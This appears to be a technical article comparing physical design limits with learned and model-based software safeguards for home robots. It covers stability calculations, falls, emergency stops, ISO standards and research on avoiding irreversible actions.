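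Learned falling may help people less. SafeFall's controller senses only the robot's own posture and movement, so it would fall the same way even if a child were underneath. It often braces with the elbows, which protects the robot's head but endangers anyone under an elbow. Even its average peak force of 1,279 newtons is more than four times the 280-newton limit used earlier for a free impact with the chest. The simulated floor was harder than a person, so the force on a person might be lower, but a person on the floor can't move out of the way.

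A robot that falls on somebody can still endanger them after the impact. A 42 kg robot weighs about 410 newtons, and if its motors have failed, it may lie on the person until somebody else lifts it off.

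## Home robots that stay upright when switched off

A home contains most of the things a factory-cell designer would remove, such as stairs, pets, children, spilled liquids and fragile objects. Aaron Edsinger of Hello Robot, which makes a wheeled home robot, gave The Robot Report a similar list that included cords and door thresholds.

Robot owners could fit stair gates and cupboard locks, as parents already do, but residents have to open every gate they pass through, and sooner or later somebody leaves one open. A rim around a kitchen worktop would get in the cook's way. A toddler can also walk up to the robot from any side, so most of the protection has to come from the robot's body.

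### The robot vacuum

Joe Jones, one of the Roomba's inventors, describes its design in *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020). An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would drain a Roomba-sized battery in about a minute, and a robot with a larger battery would not fit under the furniture. Jones and his colleagues therefore used a rotating brush, as in a hand-pushed carpet sweeper, and added a vacuum motor that draws only three watts.

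Designers keep robot vacuums small and weak to extend battery life, save space and lower the price, but this also makes them fairly harmless. A 3.5 kg robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, about the same as an apple dropped from 16 cm. No software fault can make it crush a hand or pull a pan off the stove. It can still trip somebody, catch hair in its brush or spread a pet's mess across the carpet.

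The Roomba's shape also keeps it from getting stuck. It is round, with its drive wheels on a diameter, so it takes up the same space whichever way it faces. When it bumps into something, it can always turn on the spot and drive away. Jones points out that no other shape allows such a simple and reliable escape. The round shape doesn't help if a cord jams the wheels or the robot wedges itself under a low sofa.

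These features limit how well the robot cleans. A round robot with a radius of 17 cm leaves about 62 square centimetres of floor uncovered in each corner, though a side brush can reach some of it. Jones acknowledges that the carpet-sweeper design cleaned more slowly and less deeply than a powerful vacuum. The first Roomba made up for this by running longer and more often.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, notes in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* that the robot also cannot manage even a single step up or down. A person has to carry it between floors by its handle.

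A robot that can't climb down a step can still fall down one. Robot vacuums usually avoid this with cliff sensors, which shine infrared light at the floor just ahead of the wheels. If too little light comes back, the software stops the robot and reverses it. But dirt can cover a sensor, a wheel can slip, or a child can push the robot over the edge, so a fall is unlikely but not physically impossible. If the example robot falls down a flight of stairs 2.7 metres high, it releases about 93 joules, nearly 600 times its kinetic energy when driving on a level floor.

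A strip of wood a few centimetres high would stop such a robot under any controller. At the top of a staircase, though, people could trip over it and fall. A door or stair gate is better, as long as everyone remembers to shut it.

### No-go lines

Many robot vacuums have a map on which their owners can draw lines the robot should not cross. *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019) explains how such a line can work. The robot's map divides the floor into small cells, each with a probability of being occupied. The user marks a boundary and a point on the side to be avoided, and the software sets the probability for the cells on that side to 100%. The route planner then steers around the area as if it contained a wall.

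Because there is no real wall, the line works only if the robot knows its own position. Suppose the owner draws a line 10 cm before the top of the stairs. If the robot's estimate of its position is wrong by 20 cm, the line may in effect lie 10 cm beyond the edge. A learned policy that controls the wheels directly might also not use the map at all.

Some older products use magnetic strips on the floor or infrared beacons. These don't need a map, but they can't physically stop the robot, which has to sense the signal and turn around. Sprute and colleagues add that such devices clutter the floor and limit the shape of the forbidden area.

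No-go lines work well for keeping a robot out of a bedroom for privacy or off a rug where it tends to get lost. If the robot crosses one of these lines once, somebody can send it back, but a staircase needs stronger protection.

### When a robot tips over

A robot with an arm can do much more than a robot vacuum, but the arm makes it taller and heavier and can unbalance it. A robot is *statically stable* if it can stay upright with its motors off. Its support area is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points where it touches the floor. On a level floor, a robot at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above this area.

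Let *d* be the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the nearest edge of the support area, *h* the height of the centre of mass and *m* the robot's mass. Gravity holds the robot down with a torque of *mgd* about that edge. When the robot brakes with a deceleration *a*, its inertia produces a torque of *mah* the other way. A wheel starts to lift when the second torque exceeds the first:

*a* > *gd*/*h*

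A horizontal push of force *F* at height *y* lifts a wheel when *Fy* > *mgd*. On a slope, the robot starts to tip when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds *d*/*h*.

One realistic example is Stretch 4, a home robot with a telescoping arm on a tall mast, which Hello Robot launched in May 2026. It weighs 46 kg, including 13 kg of ballast removable for transport (Hello Robot, 2026). It can carry 2.5 kg with the arm extended. Its three-wheeled base has a top speed of 0.6 metres per second (Robotic Gizmos, *Stretch 4*).

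Now take an imaginary robot with the same mass, load and number of wheels. Suppose the wheels are 18 cm from the centre of the base. They form a triangle whose sides pass only 9 cm from the centre. The body weighs 43 kg and is centred over the base. The arm weighs 3 kg, and its own centre of mass is 35 cm out when it is extended. It holds 2.5 kg at a distance of 70 cm. The robot's overall centre of mass then moves outwards by

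(3 × 35 + 2.5 × 70)/48.5 = 5.8 cm

If the arm points straight across a side of the triangle, that leaves a margin of 3.2 cm. The table assumes a centre of mass 45 cm above the floor, or 60 cm without the ballast. It shows how much braking, or how hard a push, would lift a wheel in the worst direction.

| Arrangement | Distance to nearest edge | Braking that lifts a wheel | Push at a height of 1 m that lifts a wheel |
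|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in, no load | 9.0 cm | 2.0 m/s² | 41 N |
| Arm out across a side, with load | 3.2 cm | 0.7 m/s² | 15 N |
| Arm out above a wheel, with load | 6.1 cm | 1.3 m/s² | 29 N |
| Arm out across a side, with load, no ballast | 1.1 cm | 0.2 m/s² | 4 N |

This robot can stop from 0.6 metres per second in 9 cm with its arm in, but needs 26 cm with the arm loaded and out across a side. A toddler or a dog could easily push it with a force of 15 newtons, about the weight of one and a half litres of water. If a push lifts a wheel, the robot rocks back as long as the push ends soon enough. But static stability is a limited guarantee in a home, where a door threshold can also stop the wheels suddenly.

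Pointing the arm above a wheel nearly doubles the margin against tipping and has almost no downside. Ballast also helps, but it conflicts with the advice to keep robots light and makes the robot harder to carry upstairs. If this 46 kg robot tips over, it releases about 200 joules. A wider base would be more stable but might not fit between furniture.

Weak motors can completely rule out one way of falling. When the example robot stands still, a load of about 5 kg at full reach tips it over. If the motor that raises the arm stalls below that weight, no command can make the robot tip over by lifting something. Weak wheel motors could limit braking in the same way, but the robot would then also stop slowly when a child stepped in front of it.

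Stretch 4 handles these risks partly in software. Hello Robot lists a tilt detector, speed limits that depend on the robot's pose, and joints that react to unexpected contact. The robot can therefore move faster when its arm is retracted, but only its stability when standing still is independent of the controller.

### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

On most machines, the emergency stop cuts the power to the motors. An industrial arm's brakes then hold it still, and a wheeled robot stays where it is. Brooks writes that most robots need such a button, but that the robot's makers have failed if a customer ever feels the need to press it.

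A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Even when it stands still with its centre of mass above its feet, the motors keep its ankles, knees and hips from folding. While it walks, its centre of mass is often outside the area of the foot on the ground, so it would topple even if every joint locked. Cutting the power to a robot that may be misbehaving therefore makes it fall.

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Treat the robot as a mass at height *h* on a stiff pole that pivots at the floor. While the lean is small, an initial angle *θ*₀ grows with time *t* as

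*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*))

With *h* at 84 cm, a 1-degree lean grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. The robot can fall sooner if its knees fold. Someone who presses the button because the robot has caught their sleeve may not have time to get out from under it.

The robot could instead keep its power on while it kneels or sits down, and only then cut it. Engineers already use controlled stops like this on machines that would be dangerous to halt abruptly. But on a biped, the stop relies on the battery, the sensors and the balance controller, and a fault in one of them may be the reason somebody pressed the stop button. A learned falling controller such as SafeFall has the same weakness.

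Some physical measures would work without power. Brakes that close when the current fails can hold a robot in a kneeling pose, though they can't keep it from falling mid-step. A circuit that shorts the motor windings makes the joints resist turning, so the robot sinks more slowly. Neither measure makes a walking robot statically stable. A smaller, lighter and softer body can also make a fall less harmful.

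### Three current home robots

Fauna Robotics took this last approach with Sprout, a humanoid that is 107 cm tall and weighs 22.7 kg. *Fauna Sprout* (Aldarondo, Pervan and colleagues, 2026) describes soft outer panels, few places that could pinch a finger, and motors that give way when pushed and have conservative torque limits. A safety system runs on its own processors, so it can enforce limits even if the main computer fails.

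1X sells NEO, a full-size humanoid, for household chores. According to 1X's *NEO*, the robot is 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), which is light for its height. Motors pull on tendons to move its joints, and a soft lattice covers its body.

The table compares these two robots with Stretch 4. The last two rows follow from the designs and are not test results. The fall energies assume that a humanoid's centre of mass starts at half its height and ends at floor level.

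| | Sprout | Stretch 4 | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 107 cm | 160 cm | 168 cm |
| Mass | 22.7 kg | 46 kg | 30 kg |
| Payload | 3.7 kg per arm held out in front for under 10 seconds, 0.7 kg indefinitely | 2.5 kg with arm out, 4 kg with arm in | 8 kg per arm, 25 kg carried |
| Reach | No figure given | 55 cm, plus 6 cm at the wrist | No figure given |
| Stairs | Not among its listed abilities | No | Yes, according to 1X |
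| Energy released in a fall | About 120 J | About 200 J, if it tips over | About 250 J |
| If power fails while standing | Falls or folds up | Stays upright | Falls or folds up |

Sprout's fingertips can press with no more than 12 newtons, about as much as the BaRiFlex gripper's, so a full one-litre bottle might slip. Software sets this limit, so a fault could allow a harder grip. A weaker motor would make the limit physical, but nobody could then raise it for a heavier object.

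Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge what their design gives up. They chose simple open-and-close grippers instead of hands with separate fingers, partly so that the robot can fall, crawl and get up without breaking them. They accept that Sprout's height will limit it in some places. A kitchen worktop is usually about 90 cm high, not far below the top of Sprout's head. They see Sprout as a robot for fetching and handing over objects, and sell it to developers and researchers. It can also kneel to work at a coffee table, which reduces the distance it can fall.

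Stretch 4's design instead rules out climbing stairs. For some users, this is no loss. Henry Evans, who is paralysed and has worked with Hello Robot on Stretch for years, told Robotics Center (2026) that a wheelchair user's whole environment has already been adapted for wheels. "Automobiles don't have legs, and neither should home robots," he said. But a family in a three-storey house would have to buy more than one robot or move a heavy one up and down the stairs.

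NEO is meant to do the widest range of tasks. Humanoid Guide's *1X NEO* reports that the robot can go up and down stairs, lie down and get up again. But it could fall on the stairs, and somebody may be below it. At the top of a 2.7-metre flight, it has about 800 joules more potential energy than at the bottom.

A biped is also hard to make safe with weak motors, because its legs have to be strong and fast enough to catch a stumble. 1X says that NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg) and run at up to 6.2 metres per second. At that speed it would have about 580 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 29 at its walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. A home robot has little need to run, but weaker legs might make it fall more often. Robotics & Automation News (2025) summarises a similar argument by Brooks, who says that the stiff structures and high-energy balance control of today's full-size humanoids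 make their falls dangerous. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, because he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots.

NEO's light, soft body should make ordinary contact less dangerous, and The Next Web (2026) reports that the joints in its new hands give way when pushed. The company's one numerical safety claim, that NEO scores below 250 on the car industry's Head Injury Criterion, is much weaker evidence. The company doesn't describe the collision, and in crash tests by Haddadin and colleagues, a robot scored 246 while hitting hard enough to break facial bones.

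When NEO went on sale, Fortune (2025) reported that it sometimes fell over and that a person had remotely controlled it through every task in a test by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. Remote control may help NEO do chores, but it doesn't change what happens when the power fails.

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, sued the company for wrongful termination. The complaint alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, but not that any robot injured a person. Figure denied the allegations and said it dismissed him for poor performance.

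### Standards for home and balancing robots

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for service robots outside factories and hospitals. The current edition dates from 2014. In July 2025, ISO registered the final draft of a new edition for formal approval, and in June 2026 it still listed the draft as awaiting approval.

An earlier draft of the revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate clauses on power failure and on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision. For most hazards, it follows the same order of preference as ISO 12100, and like that standard it mainly covers harm to people, not property.

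The draft excludes robot vacuums, which have their own electrical safety standards, and any robot that travels faster than 20 km/h. NEO's listed running speed is 22 km/h, which would put it outside the draft's scope. The draft also warns that some of the measurements it takes from factory standards may not suit children and elderly people, with whom a home robot may spend most of its day.

A second standard, ISO 25785-1, will specifically cover robots that have to balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, the standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies send in comments. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company that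 takes part in the work, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in about mid-2028.

But the new standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots and refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482, a general standard for service robots. The detailed work on machines that fall when switched off is therefore going into a factory standard that does not cover bipeds sold for the home.

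The market for large humanoids is still small. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 7,000 sales of humanoids taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional use in 2025 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The federation names safety standards among the obstacles to wider adoption. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, but that researchers were slow to adopt the key safety standards.

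## Software that avoids irreversible actions, compared with physical limits

Ballast, weak motors and a wheeled base always restrict a home robot, even in an empty room. The main alternative is to keep a capable body and ordinary surroundings, and use software to prevent the robot from entering states it cannot leave. Unlike a rim or a mechanical stop, software can allow a movement in one situation and block it in another.

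### A second policy that returns to the start

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together, alternating between them. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning everything to the starting arrangement.

The reset policy also provides a safety check. During training it learns a function *Q*<sub>reset</sub>(*s*, *a*), which estimates the reward it could still earn if the robot took action *a* in state *s*. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, the function estimates the probability of returning. When the forward policy proposes an action whose value is below a threshold, *Q*<sub>min</sub>, the software discards the action and hands control to the reset policy. If the reset policy then fails to return in *N* successive attempts, the software calls a person.

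These estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks from different random starting points. In most experiments, they aborted if any network's value fell below the threshold. With a single network, a simulated arm failed to learn to push a puck and still needed many manual resets.

All the tests were in simulation. A robot learning to run along a clifftop needed about a tenth as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and ended with a higher reward because it spent less time at the bottom of the cliff. The puck-pushing arm matched the reward of ordinary training with half the resets. Allowing four return attempts instead of one reduced the arm's resets by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered its reward by up to a quarter.

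This method also limits what the robot can do, because it assumes that the robot can undo at least one successful outcome of the task. In a small grid world with two equally good goals, one of them a trap, the check steered the robot to the other goal. That is useful if the trap represents a fall to the floor, but the same check would stop a robot from cracking an egg. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

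### Recognising irreversible states and asking for help

PAINT, a method from Xie and colleagues, trains a classifier to estimate how likely the current state is to be reversible. The robot works alone until the estimate falls below 0.5, then signals for help. The person who comes to reset the scene also labels the states the robot has passed through since the last visit.

The person only has to find the first irreversible state, since all later states are irreversible too. They start by judging the state halfway through the recording. If it is reversible, they search the later half, and if not, they search the earlier half. Repeated halving finds the first irreversible state among 100,000 with about 17 judgements.

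The labels also train the task policy. An action that leads to an irreversible state receives the value

(*R*<sub>min</sub> − *ε*)/(1 − *γ*)

where *R*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest ordinary reward, *ε* is a small extra penalty and *γ* is the factor by which the program discounts each later step. This is the value of earning slightly less than the worst reward for ever, so every reversible course of action scores better.

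In simulation, PAINT needed 80 resets to learn to move a mug around a table and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or about one for every 25,000 steps. Leave No Trace needed many more resets on the same tasks. But PAINT required 1,021 labels for the mug task and 2,083 for the peg task.

In a maze with trenches, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the robot could easily leave. Xie and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it reduces the area to explore. But it would limit the capability of a robot that was later given a different goal in the same maze. They also warn that if a new kind of irreversible state first appears late in training, the classifier may mistake it for a reversible one, and the robot could then stay stuck for a long time without asking for help.

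### Asking for a reset when learning stalls

People can also mislabel states, especially near-irreversible ones such as an apple behind a bowl. Zhang and Weihs avoid the need for labels by measuring how much the robot's states vary. Their software requests a reset after finding enough long stretches of experience in which this variation is below a set threshold. They also train a single policy with randomly changing goals, instead of separate forward and reset policies, so the robot practises from many different arrangements.

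Their largest saving came on a navigation task in which a simulated robot searches unfamiliar homes for an object such as a television. The table shows results after 100 million steps of training.

| When the robot was reset | Resets | Success in new homes |
|---|---|---|
| After every attempt | 2 million | 50% |
| Every 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 42% |
| Only at the start of training | 60 | 34% |
| When variety fell | 635 | 55% |

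Resets fell from 2 million to 635, a reduction of 99.97%. However, this task has, in principle, no irreversible states, because the robot only drives around a room in which nothing else moves. The result shows that most routine resets were unnecessary, not that the robot can avoid breaking things. Training also used 100 million steps, which would take a real robot more than three years at one step per second.

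The measure detects a problem only after the robot has been stuck for a while. That delay is acceptable when the robot has lost an apple, but it makes detection too late to prevent an injury.

### Checking each movement against a model

A safety filter tries to prevent the robot from reaching a bad state. In its strict form, it uses a model to predict the result of each proposed action and blocks the action unless it can verify that a safe continuation exists. This keeps the robot inside the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can remain safe.

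Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, describe a simpler filter that prevents a robot arm from colliding with itself or nearby objects. It works with different arms and policies without retraining. For each movement, it goes through these steps:

1. It builds a virtual copy of the arm and the objects around it.
2. It samples about a thousand joint positions close to the current one and checks which would cause a collision.
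3. It cuts away the parts of this region that contain collisions, then samples again, until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of the remaining region is unsafe.
4. If the region is too small in the direction of the proposed movement, it shortens the movement without changing its direction.
5. If no region passes the test within 12 rounds, it moves the arm towards the centre of the best region found.

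X-Safe checks only the next few positions, so it does not prove that the arm can stay safe indefinitely. This may be enough for a slow arm among stationary objects, because the arm can usually stop and stay where it is. It would not be enough for a walking robot, which may fall if it stops.

The filter needs the shape and position of every relevant object, and it assumes the objects stay still while it calculates. Its guarantee is probabilistic. With the settings used, each test has up to a 0.5% chance of passing a region that is more than 2% unsafe, so over ten movements the chance of at least one such error could reach 5%. The guarantee also assumes that the policy is no more likely to choose the unsafe part of a region than any other part.

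| Test | Policy alone | With X-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm picking up a can: success | 73% | 66% |
| Simulated arm: share of time in collision | 31% | Under 0.1% |
| Real arm with an unfamiliar obstacle: success | 52% | 44% |
| Real arm: runs with a collision | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Real arm: average time for a successful run | 54 s | 97 s |

This is a large gain in safety for a modest loss of success. An earlier filter reduced success on the simulated task to 53%. On the real arm, success fell from 52% to 44%, a difference of only two runs that could be chance. The extra time is a clearer drawback. Twenty-five runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to about 11%. The arm also stayed clear of obstacles when a person deliberately steered it towards them.

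X-Safe cannot yet handle moving people or spilled liquids, because it has no fast test for failures involving them. Tasks that require contact are also difficult. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a tool touches a surface, sticks or begins to slide. A proof of safety that holds before contact often fails afterwards. A filter that forbids all contact would avoid this problem, but then the robot could not wipe a table.

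### Learning what is dangerous without trying it

Suppose a robot has knocked many wooden blocks off a shelf without damaging them. It can't infer from that experience that a wine glass will break. It could learn this by dropping a glass, but that would destroy the glass.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) makes the stronger claim that, without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee the safety of even the first step of learning. This is a serious objection to relying on trial and error to prevent the worst outcomes, and more computing power alone does not answer it. Researchers have proposed several sources for the necessary knowledge.

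Robots can learn to avoid irreversible failures in simulation, where no hardware breaks. This works well for falls and collisions, which simulators reproduce fairly accurately. But *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) points out that robots with many-fingered hands still need practice on the real machine. In its method, a person takes over before an unrecoverable failure, and the program learns to predict when a person would do so. The robot can therefore learn from near misses, as long as somebody is watching and reacts in time.

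People can also supply knowledge through demonstrations or advice. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) recommends starting from a teacher's examples, because a learner exploring at random has to enter an undesirable state before it can label that state as undesirable. Demonstrations cover only the situations the teacher thought to show, so a robot that can ask questions has an advantage. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that a learner can perform well despite irreversible actions if it can consult a mentor and apply the answers to similar states. Over time, both its mistakes and its questions become rare. The proof requires that similar-looking states be similarly safe, which is doubtful for a plastic cup and a glass one.

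A third source is knowledge of how the robot moves. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave simulated walking robots a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region around its standing pose. These robots fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than robots trained with a standard method, and walked at least as well afterwards. But someone had to define the safe region and build the controller first, and on one four-legged robot, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall.

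The remaining proposal is to estimate reversibility from ordinary experience, without telling the robot what counts as damage. Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl tested this in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, using a real wheeled robot 7 cm across. The robot drove forwards, drove back the same distance and compared its distance readings from before and after. If it had pushed an object, the readings no longer matched, so it learned to treat that movement as irreversible. Within 200 to 300 steps, it could predict collisions correctly about 80% of the time.

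The robot learned this by bumping into walls, which did no harm at that size. The method also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, since moving a chair is as irreversible as breaking it if the robot cannot move it back. Later methods train a network to estimate whether one state usually comes before another. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises them for using a fixed time window, which misses slow ways of returning to an earlier state, and a single threshold for every situation. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, a method of this kind needed far more human help than PAINT.

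A rim or a weak motor also depends on prior knowledge, in this case the designer's. The designer must know that objects can fall, but needn't know which objects would break or which movements would push them off.

### Comparing software with physical limits

| | Physical limit | Learned avoidance | Model-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must know beforehand | The hazard and the strongest push or throw | The starting arrangement, and sometimes which states are irreversible | The objects, the robot's motion and a test for failure |
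| If the task policy is wrong | The limit still holds | The robot may enter a state it has not learned to avoid | The filter still works if its model is right |
| If a sensor is wrong | No effect | The robot may miss the danger | The filter may allow a dangerous movement |
| Tasks lost | Everything the limit blocks | Tasks that look impossible to undo | Few, but movements become slower |
| Who bears the cost | Users who want the blocked tasks | People who reset, label and repair | Engineers who maintain the model, and users who wait |

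A faulty or missing sensor can make an otherwise good filter fail. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A filter trained with both infrared and ordinary images succeeded in all 20 trials. A filter trained with only ordinary images failed in 85% of trials because an ordinary camera does not detect heat. A hotplate too weak to overheat the wax would have worked with either filter, but it could not be used for tasks that need more heat, such as frying an egg.

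Learned models add another way to fail. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learns to predict spills and toppling objects, for which engineers have no simple equations. The filter prevented spills on a real robot but does not yet have statistical guarantees. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that such a model can wrongly predict a safe outcome in situations unlike its training data. A learned policy is also most likely to make mistakes in those situations, so the policy and the filter may fail together.

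Software's main advantage over physical limits is that it lets a robot do more tasks, such as handing somebody an apple across the edge of a table. Engineers can also update software more easily than a mechanical stop when the task changes.

The software approach still requires frequent human help. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm chose which tasks to practise from eight that form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Its average success rate across five runs rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward pose, in 7 it could not separate objects, and in 2 an object was out of reach. A rim could have prevented at most those last 2. The others required a more skilful policy, differently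 shaped objects or a person.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, found a different pattern with a cheap home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. In two sessions, the robot called for help after two consecutive failures, much like the rule in *Leave No Trace*. People spent 10.4 seconds helping per success, 7.1 of them on cubes the arm had knocked out of reach. A single 130-second repair accounted for most of those 7.1 seconds, so the figure could easily have been different. Still, a strip of wood around the table might have saved more human time than a better rule for asking for help. Attempts right after a failure succeeded about as often as others, so some of the calls for help were unnecessary.

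### Using physical limits for the worst outcomes

A designer can choose between software filters and physical limits according to how bad a single failure would be. If a policy issues 100 dangerous commands a day and a filter blocks 99.9% of them, one gets through about every ten days. Few people would give up much capability to stop a robot from dropping an apple that often, but the same filter is far from good enough if the command could crush someone's hand. In that case, the motors should be too weak to crush a hand.

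On this principle, a kitchen robot could have weak motors, light padded links and a base that stays upright without power. A software filter could keep the arm away from glasses, and a classifier such as PAINT's could trigger a request for help when an object rolls out of reach. This software would let the robot work at an open table, and the physical measures would still protect people if it failed.

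Physical limits can also simplify the software's task. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 cm to stop. At 0.25 metres per second it needs 6 mm. If the motors cannot exceed the lower speed, a filter that predicts only a short way ahead is much more likely to be correct when it determines that the arm can stop safely.

Physical limits can also make learning safer. To learn, a robot has to experience some failures, or something like them, but a designer can limit the damage. The robot could practise with steel cups of the same shape and weight as the glass ones, while a force sensor records which impacts would have broken glass. The designer could switch to glass cups once hard impacts had become rare.

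Combining software with a physical limit can weaken the limit. Suppose a motor lowers part of a table's rim whenever the software decides the robot needs to reach the bin. The robot can again throw away an apple core, but the rim no longer works under every controller, because a wrong decision can open it at the wrong time. A person could open the rim by hand instead, or the designer could leave a permanent gap above the bin that is wide enough for scraps but too narrow for a plate.
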